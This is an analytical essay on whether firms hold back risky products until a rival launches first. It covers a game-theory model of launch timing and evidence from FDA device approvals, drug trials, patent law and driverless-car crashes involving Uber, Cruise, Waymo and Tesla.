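The unit of money is what a safe product earns in one period when only one firm sells it, say $100 million. If both firms sell in the first period, each gets half of the profit from safe products, and each pays half of *L* if its own product is unsafe, since it has half of the users. Test results stay private, but a launch in the first period reveals to everyone whether that product is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws it and the harm stops.

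Choi and colleagues concentrate on products that would lose money on average if the firms could sell them for only one period. Otherwise both firms launch immediately and are right to. This assumption is more plausible when the liability, *L*, is large. If *L* is also $100 million, the product must be more likely than not to be unsafe, but if *L* were $900 million, a product with just over a 10 percent chance of being unsafe would qualify.

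### Fear of missing out and preemption

If a firm expects its rival to launch in the first period, its gain from launching too, rather than holding back, is what Choi and colleagues call the fear-of-missing-out incentive. If it expects its rival to hold back, its gain from launching alone, rather than also holding back, is the preemption incentive. The outcome depends on whether each incentive is positive or negative.

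| | Preemption incentive is positive | Preemption incentive is negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear-of-missing-out incentive is positive** | Both launch early | Either both launch early or neither does |
| **Fear-of-missing-out incentive is negative** | One launches early | Neither launches early |

Suppose testing is perfect, λ is 0.58, *L* is 100 and the two periods count equally. A firm that sells its product alone in the first period has a 42 percent chance of earning 100 and a 58 percent chance of losing 100, so it loses 16 on average. If both firms launch, they split this loss and each loses 8 on average.

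The early firm weighs this loss against a larger market share in the second period, which matters only if both products turn out to be safe. With identical risks (ρ = 1), the chance of that is 42 percent. If *k* is 0.9, the early firm sells to 90 percent of the market instead of half, which is worth 40, so the expected gain is 16.8. This slightly exceeds the loss of 16, so each firm launches early whatever the other does. The result is a race to the bottom, in which both firms release early although both would earn more if they both tested first. Testing first is better because the tests are perfect and an early launch teaches the firms nothing extra.

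If the risks are unrelated, the chance that both products are safe is only 18 percent, and the gain from early entry falls to about 7. That is less than half of the loss, so neither firm launches early. Similar products make racing more attractive here because a firm with a safe product is more likely to face a rival that also has one.

Similar products also make a rival's launch more informative, which has the opposite effect. If a firm's product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe and passes a test that catches 80 percent of unsafe products, the chance that it is unsafe drops to 23 percent. If the rival's product then fails in public, and the correlation between the two products' safety is 0.5, that chance rises to 44 percent and the firm still launches. With a correlation of 0.8, it rises to 70 percent and the firm stays out.

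With the lower correlation, the rival's failure doesn't change the firm's decision, so the firm gains little by watching, but with the higher one, watching could save it from an expensive mistake. Doubt about safety therefore encourages firms to wait for a rival mostly when their products are alike and their own tests are poor.

Choi and colleagues also find a reason to wait that involves no learning. When the risks are unrelated and going first brings little advantage, a firm may wait in the hope that its rival will fail and have to leave, leaving the firm alone in the market in the second period.

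### Three regimes

Choi and colleagues compare what the firms do with what would earn them the most together. They define insufficient entry as fewer firms launching early than would maximize joint profit. This happens when each firm leaves the public test to the other. (Joint profit ignores harm to people outside the two firms, so the best outcome for the firms may be a bad one for society.)

With *L* set at 100 and equal weight on the two periods, they find three regimes as the chance of an unsafe product increases:

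- **Race to the bottom.** This regime applies when the risk is relatively low and the first-mover advantage is large enough. The boundary is at *k* = λ / (2 − 2λ). When λ is 0.58, *k* has to be above 0.69, and when λ is 0.63, it has to be above 0.85.
- **Insufficient entry.** This applies when *k* is below the boundary. Once λ passes two thirds, no first-mover advantage is large enough to cause a race to the bottom, so this regime applies whatever *k* is.
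- **No distortion.** Above a λ of about 0.73, neither firm launches early, and neither would if they decided together.

A regime's name identifies the mistake that firms can make at some combinations of test accuracy and correlation, though they don't always make it. Both mistakes usually occur at middling levels of test accuracy. The classification assumes that when two outcomes are possible, the firms settle on the one that is better for both. If they don't, fear of missing out can cause a race to the bottom in the insufficient-entry regime too.

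### Two worked cases

Now suppose that the risks are identical, *L* is 100 and both periods count equally. The payoffs of Choi and colleagues then simplify to four formulas, in units of $100 million:

- Both launch early, and each earns ½ × [2(1 − λ) − λ].
- One launches early, and it earns (1 − λ)(1 + *k*) − λ.
- The firm that holds back while its rival launches earns (1 − λ)(1 − *k*).
- Neither launches early, and each earns ½ × (1 − λ) − ½ × λ(1 − β²).

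A firm that waits for its rival pays no liability when the risks are identical, so the third formula has no liability term. In the last formula, the firms learn only from their own tests. If the products are unsafe, at least one test misses the problem with probability 1 − β², and then at least one firm pays liability.

In the first case, λ is 0.58 and testing is good, with a β of 0.9. The table gives each firm's expected profit in millions of dollars.

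| First-period outcome | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both launch (each firm) | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| One launches (the firm that launches) | 21.8 | 9.2 |
| One launches (the firm that holds back) | 4.2 | 16.8 |
| Neither launches (each firm) | 15.5 | 15.5 |

When *k* is 0.9, a firm whose rival launches gets 13.0 by launching too and 4.2 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the firm gets 21.8 by launching and 15.5 by holding back. Launching is better either way, so both firms launch and earn 13.0 each, although each would have earned 15.5 if both had held back to test first.

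When *k* is 0.6, both comparisons reverse. Holding back is now worth more than launching, whether the rival launches (16.8 against 13.0) or holds back (15.5 against 9.2). Both firms therefore hold back, and each is 2.5 better off than in the race. The product and the tests are the same in both columns, and the combined profit when one firm launches alone is still 26, so *k* only affects how the firms divide it.

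For values of *k* between about 0.69 and 0.75, either both firms launch early or neither does. At 0.72, for example, a firm that launches early alone would earn 14.2, less than the 15.5 it would earn if both waited, so each waits if it expects the other to wait. But a firm that waits while the other launches would earn only 11.8, so if either expects the other to launch, which could happen because of a rumor, both do.

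In the second case, the product is a little riskier, with a λ of 0.63, and testing is worse, with a β of 0.7.

| First-period outcome | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both launch (each firm) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| One launches (the firm that launches) | 7.3 | −3.8 |
| One launches (the firm that holds back) | 3.7 | 14.8 |
| Neither launches (each firm) | 2.4 | 2.4 |

When *k* is 0.9, both firms launch early, and this time they are right to, because each earns 5.5 instead of the 2.4 it would earn if both relied on their weak tests. When *k* falls to 0.6, neither launches, since a firm that launched alone would lose 3.8 and a firm whose rival launched would rather wait and watch. Joint profit falls from 11 to just under 5. The lower *k*, which helped the firms in the first case, here prevents an early release that was worth making.

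Firms with good tests and firms with poor tests would look equally cautious from outside when they hold back, but their reasons differ. With good tests, a firm that holds back would earn 16.8 if its rival went first and 15.5 if nobody did, so the rival's choice matters little and the firm is mainly waiting for its own test. With poor tests, it would earn 14.8 if its rival went first but only 2.4 if nobody did, so it badly wants the rival to launch.

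When *k* is between about 0.77 and 0.85 in the second case, exactly one firm should launch early. At 0.8, the early firm earns 3.6 and the other earns 7.4. Choi and colleagues count this as efficient, because with identical risks one public test is as good as two. But their theory doesn't determine which firm goes first, and each would prefer that the other did. If each firm decides at random, as in the war of attrition, each launches early with a probability of 38 percent, and the chance that neither does is also about 38 percent.

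In the second case, early release is best for these firms only because neither can see the other's test results. If they pooled their results, an unsafe product would get through only if both tests missed it, which has a 9 percent chance of happening. Each firm would then earn 15.7 by holding back, almost three times what it earns when both launch.

### What the model leaves out

Choi and colleagues model two identical firms, and their result may not hold if the firms differ. In the first case with *k* at 0.6, a judgment-proof firm that could pay only $20 million in damages would make about 56 by launching first and about 20 by holding back, so it would launch while its wealthier rival watched. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real AI companies differ in how they approach safety.

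They also assume that harm ends when the firm withdraws the product. If harm continued to fall on the leader in the second period, neither firm would launch early in the first case, even with *k* at 0.9. Lasting harm therefore makes waiting more likely, as long as it falls on the leader. But if a disaster also ruined the follower, a firm would gain less by waiting.

The model counts liability as the only cost of failure and leaves out damage to reputation. Evidence from car recalls suggests that whoever fails first loses more, which would make leading less attractive. But customers might also turn against the whole technology, and then the follower would suffer too. The results also depend on how the firms split liability. If two unsafe products caused separate accidents and each firm had to pay the full 100, each would lose 16 by launching together in the first case. With *k* at 0.9, only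 one firm would then launch early, and the race to the bottom would disappear.

Firms in the model can't choose how much to spend on safety either, so λ and β stay fixed whatever they expect their rivals to do. A firm that has decided to wait might use the time to build a better test, or it might spend less on testing because it expects its rival's customers to find the problems.

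## Do drug and device makers wait for a rival to go first?

Medicines and medical devices can kill people, and their makers hear about each other's failures quickly. If fear of failing first makes any firms wait, it should make these firms wait. Their industries are also easier to study than most, because regulators record when companies apply for approval and when they get it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug or high-risk device before anyone can sell it.

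The records show that going first can cost extra and that companies learn from rivals' failures. They offer much less evidence that companies hold back a finished product until a rival has launched.

### The first device through the regulator

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) measures the disadvantage to a medical device maker of being the regulator's first case. The FDA sorts devices into narrow categories, each with its own product code. Stern compared the time that the first device in each category, the pioneer, spent in the approval process with the time that the first follower spent. The data cover 1977 to 2007, according to an earlier summary by Stern, and include 847 approvals in 249 categories, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

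Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in the process than the first followers. This implies about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for first followers.

Stern found little relation between how novel a device's technology was and how long its approval took. The delays were mostly procedural, because companies didn't know which data to submit and the FDA didn't know how to judge what it received. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of a defibrillator that used familiar technology but was still delayed because it fell under a new product code. Stern also looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA had published guidance. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. The FDA can therefore reduce much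 of this first-mover penalty by publishing guidance.

Stern roughly estimates that the delay costs a pioneer at least 7 percent of the cost of developing a high-risk device and getting it approved. Earlier accounts of the work put the loss at 7 or 8 percent of the product's expected lifetime revenue, which could be much more. Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, cite development costs of $31 million to $94 million for a new device, and 7 percent of the higher figure is about $6.6 million.

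The delay probably doesn't make leading worth less than following for most device makers. When a reader asked whether the first product still had economic advantages that might offset the delay, Stern (2013) answered "absolutely", but added that the delay shortens the pioneer's time alone on the market. Earlier studies had found the opposite for drugs, with the pioneer getting through approval faster than its followers.

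The delay may matter more to a company that is short of cash. Stern found that financially constrained firms made up a 25 to 52 percent smaller share of pioneers than of followers. For example, if they were 40 percent of followers, they would be 19 to 30 percent of pioneers.

The war of attrition might lead us to expect the opposite, since a newcomer with no other income can least afford to wait and should give in first. The reason is probably that the penalty here is extra months without revenue, which hurt a poor company most, whereas a scandal would do more harm to a company with a reputation to lose. But poor companies may also avoid new kinds of device because the research is expensive, whatever the FDA does. Stern's results don't show them holding back a device that was ready.

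Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that entry and innovation rose when the FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device, and that innovation rose most among smaller, less experienced firms. Those rules had burdened every entrant, not just the first, so the result shows that approval costs deter small firms but doesn't show whether small firms would rather go second.

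Small firms behave differently where they can avoid the regulator. Participants in *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, said drug companies held back while many start-ups launched products without contacting regulators first. Some argued that this restraint had made the field less responsible, because it left more of the work to firms with looser procedures. These are opinions from people in the business, but relying on caution does carry the risk that only the careful companies will practice it.

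A later study, *Market competition among manufacturers of novel high-risk therapeutic devices* (Rathi, Johnston and colleagues, 2023), gives Stern's main result only partial support. It covers 97 new types of device that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2018, of which only 40 had a competitor of the same type by February 2022. Among those 40, the median review took 14.2 months for the first device and 10.6 for the second. The first is again 34 percent longer, but the differences between first, second and third devices could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). The FDA had also expedited 45 percent of the first devices and only 12 percent of the later ones, which would shorten the first devices' reviews and hide part of any penalty for going first.

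The second device won approval a median of 25.6 months after the first, long enough for some companies to have waited for the FDA's decision on the first device before applying. But a quarter of the second devices were approved within six months of the first. Most reviews of second devices took longer than six months, so those companies had probably applied before they knew whether the FDA would approve the first device.

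### When a rival's drug fails

Drug trials give a clearer view of what companies learn from each other. A drug goes through three phases of human trials, and phase II is usually the first real test of whether it works. Only about 16 percent of drugs that enter phase II win FDA approval. These odds might seem low enough to put drug makers below the threshold in Hoppe-Wewetzer's model, where firms stop racing and hope that a rival will go first.

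Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 phase II projects, each one drug for one disease, between 1997 and 2014. Whenever a company dropped a drug in phase II or III, Krieger checked whether its competitors dropped theirs within six months. Krieger compared the competitors' projects with others for the same disease that had spent the same length of time in phase II but had no recent news of a competitor dropping a drug.

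| What the failed drug had in common with the company's own | Change in the rate of dropping the company's own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease and same biological mechanism | 109 percent higher |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 17 percent higher |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change |

The 109 percent is an increase in a small number. Companies officially end about 1.2 percent of phase II projects in an average quarter, so doubling brings the rate to about 2.5 percent. About 95 percent of projects would still survive the six months after a close competitor's failure, at least on paper. (Krieger notes that some of them are "zombie projects", which the company has stopped working on without announcing it.)

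Krieger tested whether two similar drugs might fail at about the same time without either company learning from the other. Exits don't rise in the nine months before the competitor's announcement, and the effect is about the same among young projects, most of which could not yet have finished their own first phase II trial.

Losing a competitor can make a drug more valuable. When few companies are working on a disease and one of them drops a drug with a different mechanism from the others' drugs, the others become less likely to quit. When the mechanism is the same, the doubt about the science outweighs the benefit of less competition.

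So companies do learn from each other, and some abandon a drug because of what they learn, but that is different from waiting. If followers were waiting to see the leader's results, we would expect them to react more strongly to failures than leaders do. Krieger found that companies that had entered phase II before the failed competitor reacted at least as strongly as those that entered after it.

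A drug company can learn from its rivals without waiting for them. It pays for its trials over many years and can stop at any point, so it can start alongside the others and quit if one of them gets bad results. Companies end projects about 24 percent more often when more than the median number of competitors are using the same mechanism. Krieger takes this as a sign that companies put riskier drugs into trials when they expect to learn of problems from rivals' results.

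In spring 2018, for example, Incyte announced the failure of epacadostat, a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited the competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers stopped three trials of an IDO drug it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal. All three companies were already running trials when the news came.

Krieger estimates, very roughly, that this kind of learning led firms to end 129 projects they would otherwise have continued and to shift more than $2 billion of research spending. The data can't show how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked.

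A rival's failure can have the opposite effect when the product is already on the market. In 2005 Guidant recalled several of its implantable defibrillators after patients died, and it didn't submit a new one to the FDA for six years. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in rapid succession. Ball and colleagues found that device recalls from 2003 to 2015 slowed the recalling company's own new products, while its competitors brought out minor improvements faster. One faulty brand of defibrillator doesn't cast much doubt on whether defibrillators work, so rivals probably had more reason to pursue Guidant's customers than to delay their own models.

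### Two deaths in clinical trials

In January 2016 a volunteer died in Rennes, France, during the first human trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial. Five others went to hospital, four with neurological injuries. The drug blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's "feel-good" molecules.

Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, was testing another FAAH blocker in two phase II trials. It decided to halt them on 17 January, according to BioPharma Dive. BioCentury's *Janssen halts trials of FAAH inhibitor* (2016) says that about 120 patients had taken the drug by then and that the company had no reports of serious side effects. No regulator forced the decision, which Fierce Biotech's *J&J halts a depression program* describes as a voluntary suspension until more information came to light.

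Janssen had some reason to worry that its drug shared the danger of Bial's. An expert report for ANSM, the French medicines agency, said that Bial's molecule resembled earlier ones from Pfizer and Janssen. In the previous section's terms, the products' risks looked highly correlated.

It turned out to be low. ANSM's expert committee found that the cause went beyond blocking FAAH and most likely involved Bial's molecule itself, according to the agency's *“FAAH inhibitors” CSST Summary of conclusions* (2016). CenterWatch's *FDA finds U.S. drugs related to French BIA 10-2474 do not pose similar safety risks* reports that the FDA also decided the toxicity was unique to Bial's drug. This finding could allow the suspended Janssen and Pfizer studies to proceed, according to Scrip's *French Trial Tragedy*.

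Janssen was already in phase II when Bial was in phase I, so it hadn't been waiting for Bial to go first. It stopped to find out whether the accident had any bearing on its own drug, which was sensible given what it knew that week.

The final report for ANSM counts more than ten FAAH blockers in development up to 2016. None had reached the market, in many cases because they didn't work well enough. Firms mostly abandoned these drugs for reasons other than fear, though someone who knew only about the accident and the lack of any product could easily think otherwise.

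In 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania treated Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, in a gene therapy trial. They injected him with a modified adenovirus, a kind of virus that can cause colds, which carried a working copy of the gene he needed. He died four days later after a severe immune reaction. The FDA stopped the trial and, in January 2000, suspended the other human trials at the university's gene therapy institute. Its inspectors found serious faults in how the researchers had run the study, including a failure to report earlier side effects promptly.

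Here the risk was partly shared. Other groups were also using adenoviruses, and a high dose in the bloodstream could be dangerous in any of their trials. A committee advising the National Institutes of Health later concluded that such trials could continue with more care over dosing and monitoring. Many researchers moved to other viruses. The first gene therapy the FDA approved for an inherited disease, in 2017, used an adeno-associated virus, which is not an adenovirus despite its name.

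One death doesn't explain all of those 18 years. Early gene therapies often did little for patients, and in 2002 and 2003 doctors in Paris reported leukemia in children they had treated with a gene therapy that used another type of virus. Regulators also ordered some of the stoppages, so the companies that obeyed weren't choosing to let a rival go first.

### Racing to be first in a class

The best evidence against waiting comes from follow-on or "me-too" drugs, which work in the same way as an earlier drug or have a similar structure. If their makers had waited for the pioneer to succeed, they would have begun work after its approval. DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, studied five decades of patent and development histories and found that most had begun earlier. Several companies usually develop drugs of the same class at the same time, and the first to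 finish gets called the pioneer. An industry association partly funded the research, but DiMasi and Faden conducted it independently.

DiMasi's center at Tufts University later repeated the study for classes whose first drug won approval between 1998 and 2011. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that in classes whose first drug was approved from 2005 to 2011, 90 percent of the later drugs had reached phase I by the time of that approval, 83 percent phase II and 57 percent phase III. Pharmafile adds that all of the later drugs already had a patent filing somewhere in the world, and that the first drug approved had often started after its rivals.

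The average time that the first drug in a class had the market to itself also fell, from nine years in the 1960s to 2.3 years in the 2000s, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Me-Too's Struggle* (2010).

These figures cover only drugs that reached the market, so they leave out any company that shelved its drug after watching a rival. The drop from 83 percent in phase II to 57 percent in phase III could mean that some companies start early but put off the most expensive trials until they have seen the leader's results. It could also mean that those companies were simply behind. The Tufts studies show that most followers don't wait for the pioneer to succeed before starting work, but they can't rule out some slowing down along the way.

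Firms gain less from launching first than all this racing suggests. Cha and Yu (2014), in *Pharma's first-to-market advantage*, analyzed 492 drugs in 131 classes for the consultancy McKinsey. Ten years after the first launch in a class, the first drug's market share was on average six percentage points above an equal split. The first drug led the market in fewer than half of the classes, and a lead of a year or less brought no advantage. Lipitor was the fifth drug in its class, launched nine years after Mevacor, the first, but its annual sales reached twice Mevacor's peak, according to Reuters Events' *Which Is More Important for Commercial Success*.

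Being first may be getting more valuable, though. In a 2013 article for *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Schulze and Ringel of the Boston Consulting Group compared launch timing with how well the drugs worked. They found that being the best drug in a class had historically been as good as being the first, but that this had become less true. Cha and Yu's later figures also show the pioneer's advantage rising, from five percentage points for launches before about 2000 to ten points for launches after that.

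In a market with two drugs, a ten-point advantage would mean a *k* of 0.6. The imaginary firms in the previous section held back at that value, yet drug companies race. The comparison is loose, partly because Cha and Yu counted only drugs with more than $100 million in annual sales, which leaves out pioneers that failed. Most drugs also fail in trials, before they are sold to customers they could harm. But much of the explanation is that patent law makes waiting expensive.

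### Paying firms to go first

A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies file long before their trials end. Waiting therefore uses up years in which a company could sell the drug without competition from copies. Krieger gives this as the reason a wait-and-see strategy is costly.

Suppose a drug has a 16 percent chance of approval and would earn $150 million for each year on the market under patent. Its phase II trial costs $40 million, within the range of $13 million to $80 million that Krieger cites. If the company waits two and a half years for a rival's phase II results, it loses 0.16 × 2.5 × 150, or $60 million, in expected earnings. It saves the $40 million if the rival's drug fails. About 68 percent of phase II drugs never reach phase III, so the expected saving is about $27 million at most, and the company should start now rather than wait.

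American law restores up to five years of the patent protection that a drug loses to testing and review. But it deducts any period in which the company didn't pursue approval diligently, so a company can't count on recovering time it spent waiting for a rival. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* explains that devices in the European Union get no time back. It describes an economic model in which giving the riskiest devices up to three more years of protection would raise development effort by about 13 percent.

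Data exclusivity deals with informational spillover more directly. Without it, a generic manufacturer not blocked by a patent could get a copy approved by relying on trials the original company paid for. In the United States, a drug with a new active ingredient generally gets five years of data exclusivity, and a new biological drug gets twelve.

But a rival that runs trials on its own molecule can enter at any time and gets its own period of exclusivity, even if its drug is the fifth in its class. Data exclusivity therefore protects the first drug from copies but does little to make going first more attractive than following.

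Exclusivity can even cause delay. Fowler (2020) studied new versions of existing drugs, which get a fixed period of exclusivity that begins at approval. If a new version would mostly take sales from the company's own older drug, the company has a reason to hold it back so that its exclusivity outlasts the original's. The company may then keep a finished product off the market, but this doesn't show that it is waiting for a rival, because a monopolist would have the same reason to delay.

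American law also provides a payment that seems designed to end a waiting game. A generic manufacturer can challenge a brand-name drug's patent in court. If it wins, the patent usually can't be enforced against anyone, so other manufacturers benefit without paying for the lawsuit. Suppose a challenge is sure to succeed but costs $10 million, and each manufacturer would earn $8 million once the patent was gone. A company would lose $2 million by suing but earn $8 million if another company sued instead, so they all wait.

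The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 therefore gives the first challenger 180 days in which the FDA can't approve other manufacturers' generic versions. If those days are worth an extra $30 million, the company that sues earns $28 million and the others still earn $8 million, so every company wants to be first. Some companies had people camp outside the FDA's offices to file first, until the agency let all the challengers that filed on the first day share the reward.

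But the law rewards the first company to file, and that company doesn't always launch quickly. Some makers of brand-name drugs paid the first challenger to drop its case and stay off the market for years. This could hold up the other generic manufacturers too, because their 180-day wait often didn't begin until the first challenger had launched. In 2003 Congress added rules that can strip a first challenger of its reward if it takes too long to launch.

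## Did one company's crash slow the other makers of driverless cars?

Drug makers lose patent years when they wait. Makers of driverless cars have much less of a deadline, and one death can put all of them in the news, so they seem more likely to wait for each other.

A crash can slow an industry in three ways. The company whose car crashed may stop, by choice or by order. Its rivals may pause because the public or regulators blame driverless cars in general. Or rivals may hold back to learn from what went wrong. In the episodes below, the companies that crashed lost a lot of time and a few rivals paused, but there is almost no evidence that any company kept a finished service off the road to learn from another's failure.

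### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The car was on a test drive, with an Uber employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A road test carries some of the same risk as a launch, because any failure happens in public.

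Uber stopped its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto the day after the crash (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*). A week later Arizona's governor, who had attracted driverless-car companies with light regulation, suspended Uber's testing there (Korosec, 2018, *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*). Uber shut down its Arizona operation two months after the crash (METRO Magazine). Its cars didn't drive themselves on public roads again until December 2018, about nine months after the crash, in a small trial in Pittsburgh. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the whole program to Aurora, a start-up. The crash doesn't fully explain the sale, because the pandemic had also cut Uber's income from rides and investors wanted the company to stop losing money.

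Other companies responded in different ways, according to The Drive, Computerworld and AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018).

| Company | What it did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Suspended tests on public roads | To give its test drivers time to recover emotionally |
| Nvidia | Suspended tests on public roads worldwide | To learn from the crash |
| nuTonomy | Suspended tests in Boston | The city asked it to |
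| Hyundai | Planned to move more cautiously | Concern after the crash |
| BMW | Carried on | It said the crash did not affect its project |

Only nuTonomy's pause clearly came from officials worrying about the whole industry, and it was short. Boston had reportedly let nuTonomy start again by the time Nvidia's pause was in the news. Toyota's stated reason involved neither blame nor learning, though a company worried about its reputation might prefer to give such a reason.

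Nvidia's explanation comes closest to describing a firm that waits in order to learn. But Nvidia paused its tests to understand an accident, and wasn't holding back a product until a rival had sold one. It also supplied Uber, so it had more reason than most companies to check whether its own technology shared the problem.

The official findings took much longer than any company seemed willing to wait. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), 20 months after the crash. It found that the employee behind the wheel had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had done a poor job of assessing its risks and supervising its operators. Most of these problems were specific to Uber, so a rival with better supervision had little reason to expect the same accident.

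Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, didn't wait for the findings. Within a week of the crash, its chief executive, John Krafcik, told car dealers that Waymo's system would have handled the same situation. On 27 March, the day Nvidia announced its pause, Waymo said it planned to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars for its fleet. That December it began charging passengers for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, a few miles from where Herzberg died.

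### Share prices, surveys and test miles

Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 percent on the day it announced its pause, erasing more than $11 billion of its market value, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia halts self-driving tests in wake of Uber accident* (2018). Part of the fall had nothing to do with cars, since the Nasdaq index fell almost 3 percent that day. The remaining five points or so could reflect blame spreading to Nvidia, its ties to Uber, or the pause itself. One company's fall on one day is weak evidence, so the car recall research described earlier, which compares many announcements, is a better guide to how investors spread blame.

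Public trust also fell. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers who said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018. The Tempe crash may not account for the whole rise, because a Tesla driver using the car's driver-assistance system died in California five days after Herzberg.

The two market leaders more than tripled their test driving in California in the reporting year that included the crash, according to the mileage reports the state requires annually. Waymo reported about 350,000 miles for the year to November 2017 and about 1.3 million for the next year. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), went from about 130,000 to about 450,000. More than three months of the second year came before the crash, and the companies might have expanded even faster without it. But if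 fear had made either of them wait for somebody else to go first, that company would probably have driven less.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares the average level of reported incident risk in the six months before and after each of 17 events in the industry's history, including three fatal crashes and eight regulatory actions. The level fell by 0.68 standard deviations after the Tempe crash and rose by 0.37 after Cruise's shutdown in 2023. None of the 17 changes was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

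The paper treats this null result as informative, but I would not read it as showing that crashes have no effect — 

six months on either side of an event is a short time, and a real change of that size could easily go unnoticed. The measure also counts reported incidents, which can fall because companies drive less or because they drive better. Uber's crash and Uber's suspension of testing appear as two separate events, but they happened almost together and have identical results, so the method can't separate the crash from the response to it.

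### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), several of the car's sensors picked up signs that a person was under it, but its software failed to recognize the situation. Pulling over was meant to be a safety feature, but the car began doing so almost instantly, before Cruise's remote staff could assess what had happened.

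Cruise made things worse by not volunteering that its car had dragged the woman. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying passengers (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). KQED reported that the DMV acted partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the full details. Cruise could still test with a safety driver (Hull and Welch, *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*, 2023), but within days it took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, and it then cut 24 percent of its staff.

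Cruise went back to supervised testing in 2024, but it never carried paying passengers in driverless cars again. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM blamed an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand.

The crash and the cover-up probably hastened GM's exit, because Cruise lost a year in which Waymo was growing. But Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo AI, their driverless car venture, in October 2022 without any comparable scandal. Robotaxis were expensive enough to make large carmakers quit even without a crash. Waymo had also already gone first, so GM wasn't stepping back to let another company do so.

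### Why Waymo kept expanding

Some officials tried to use Cruise's failure to restrict all robotaxi companies. On the day the DMV suspended Cruise, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, again asked California's utilities commission to reverse its approval of unlimited robotaxi expansion (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). But the DMV left Waymo's permits alone, and in March 2024 the commission allowed Waymo to expand into Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco. Because Cruise had withheld information, regulators could easily treat the problem as specific to Cruise.

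Waymo also had its own safety data from about 7 million miles without a human driver. In a comparison it published in December 2023, its cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 2.78 for human drivers on similar roads. Because it had these results and used different software from Cruise, Waymo had less to learn from Cruise's accident than a newcomer would.

A rival's failure can also be an opportunity, as it was for Medtronic and St. Jude Medical after Guidant's recalls. Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, 50,000 a year later and 100,000 by August 2024. Cruise's absence probably explains little of this growth, because Waymo had a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024 and so already had more willing customers than it could serve. Waymo probably benefited more in the longer term, because it had no driverless competitor in San Francisco until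 Amazon's Zoox began offering free rides there in 2025.

Uber and Cruise were both trying to catch up with Waymo when they failed. Waymo had launched earlier and avoided a comparable disaster. The heaviest penalty therefore fell on the first company to fail, which wasn't the first to launch. A company that expects to launch safely has little reason to let a less careful rival go first, particularly if the rival's failure might bring new restrictions for everybody.

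### Tesla arrives in Austin

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, about three months after Waymo opened its service there. Launching soon after a rival is one of the three signs of waiting, but the other two are missing. Tesla followed Waymo because its product wasn't ready much earlier. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but the Austin service started with 10 to 12 cars and a Tesla employee in each. Tesla also showed little sign of fear, since it had sold driver-assistance software to the public for years while federal officials investigated crashes involving the software.

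Since then both companies have grown quickly. The table combines figures from *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet in late 2026 | 4,488 | More than 1,300 |
| Autonomous miles | Over 200 million by August 2026 | Over 10 million by December 2026 |
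| Where it operates | 15 metropolitan areas | Mostly Texas and Florida |

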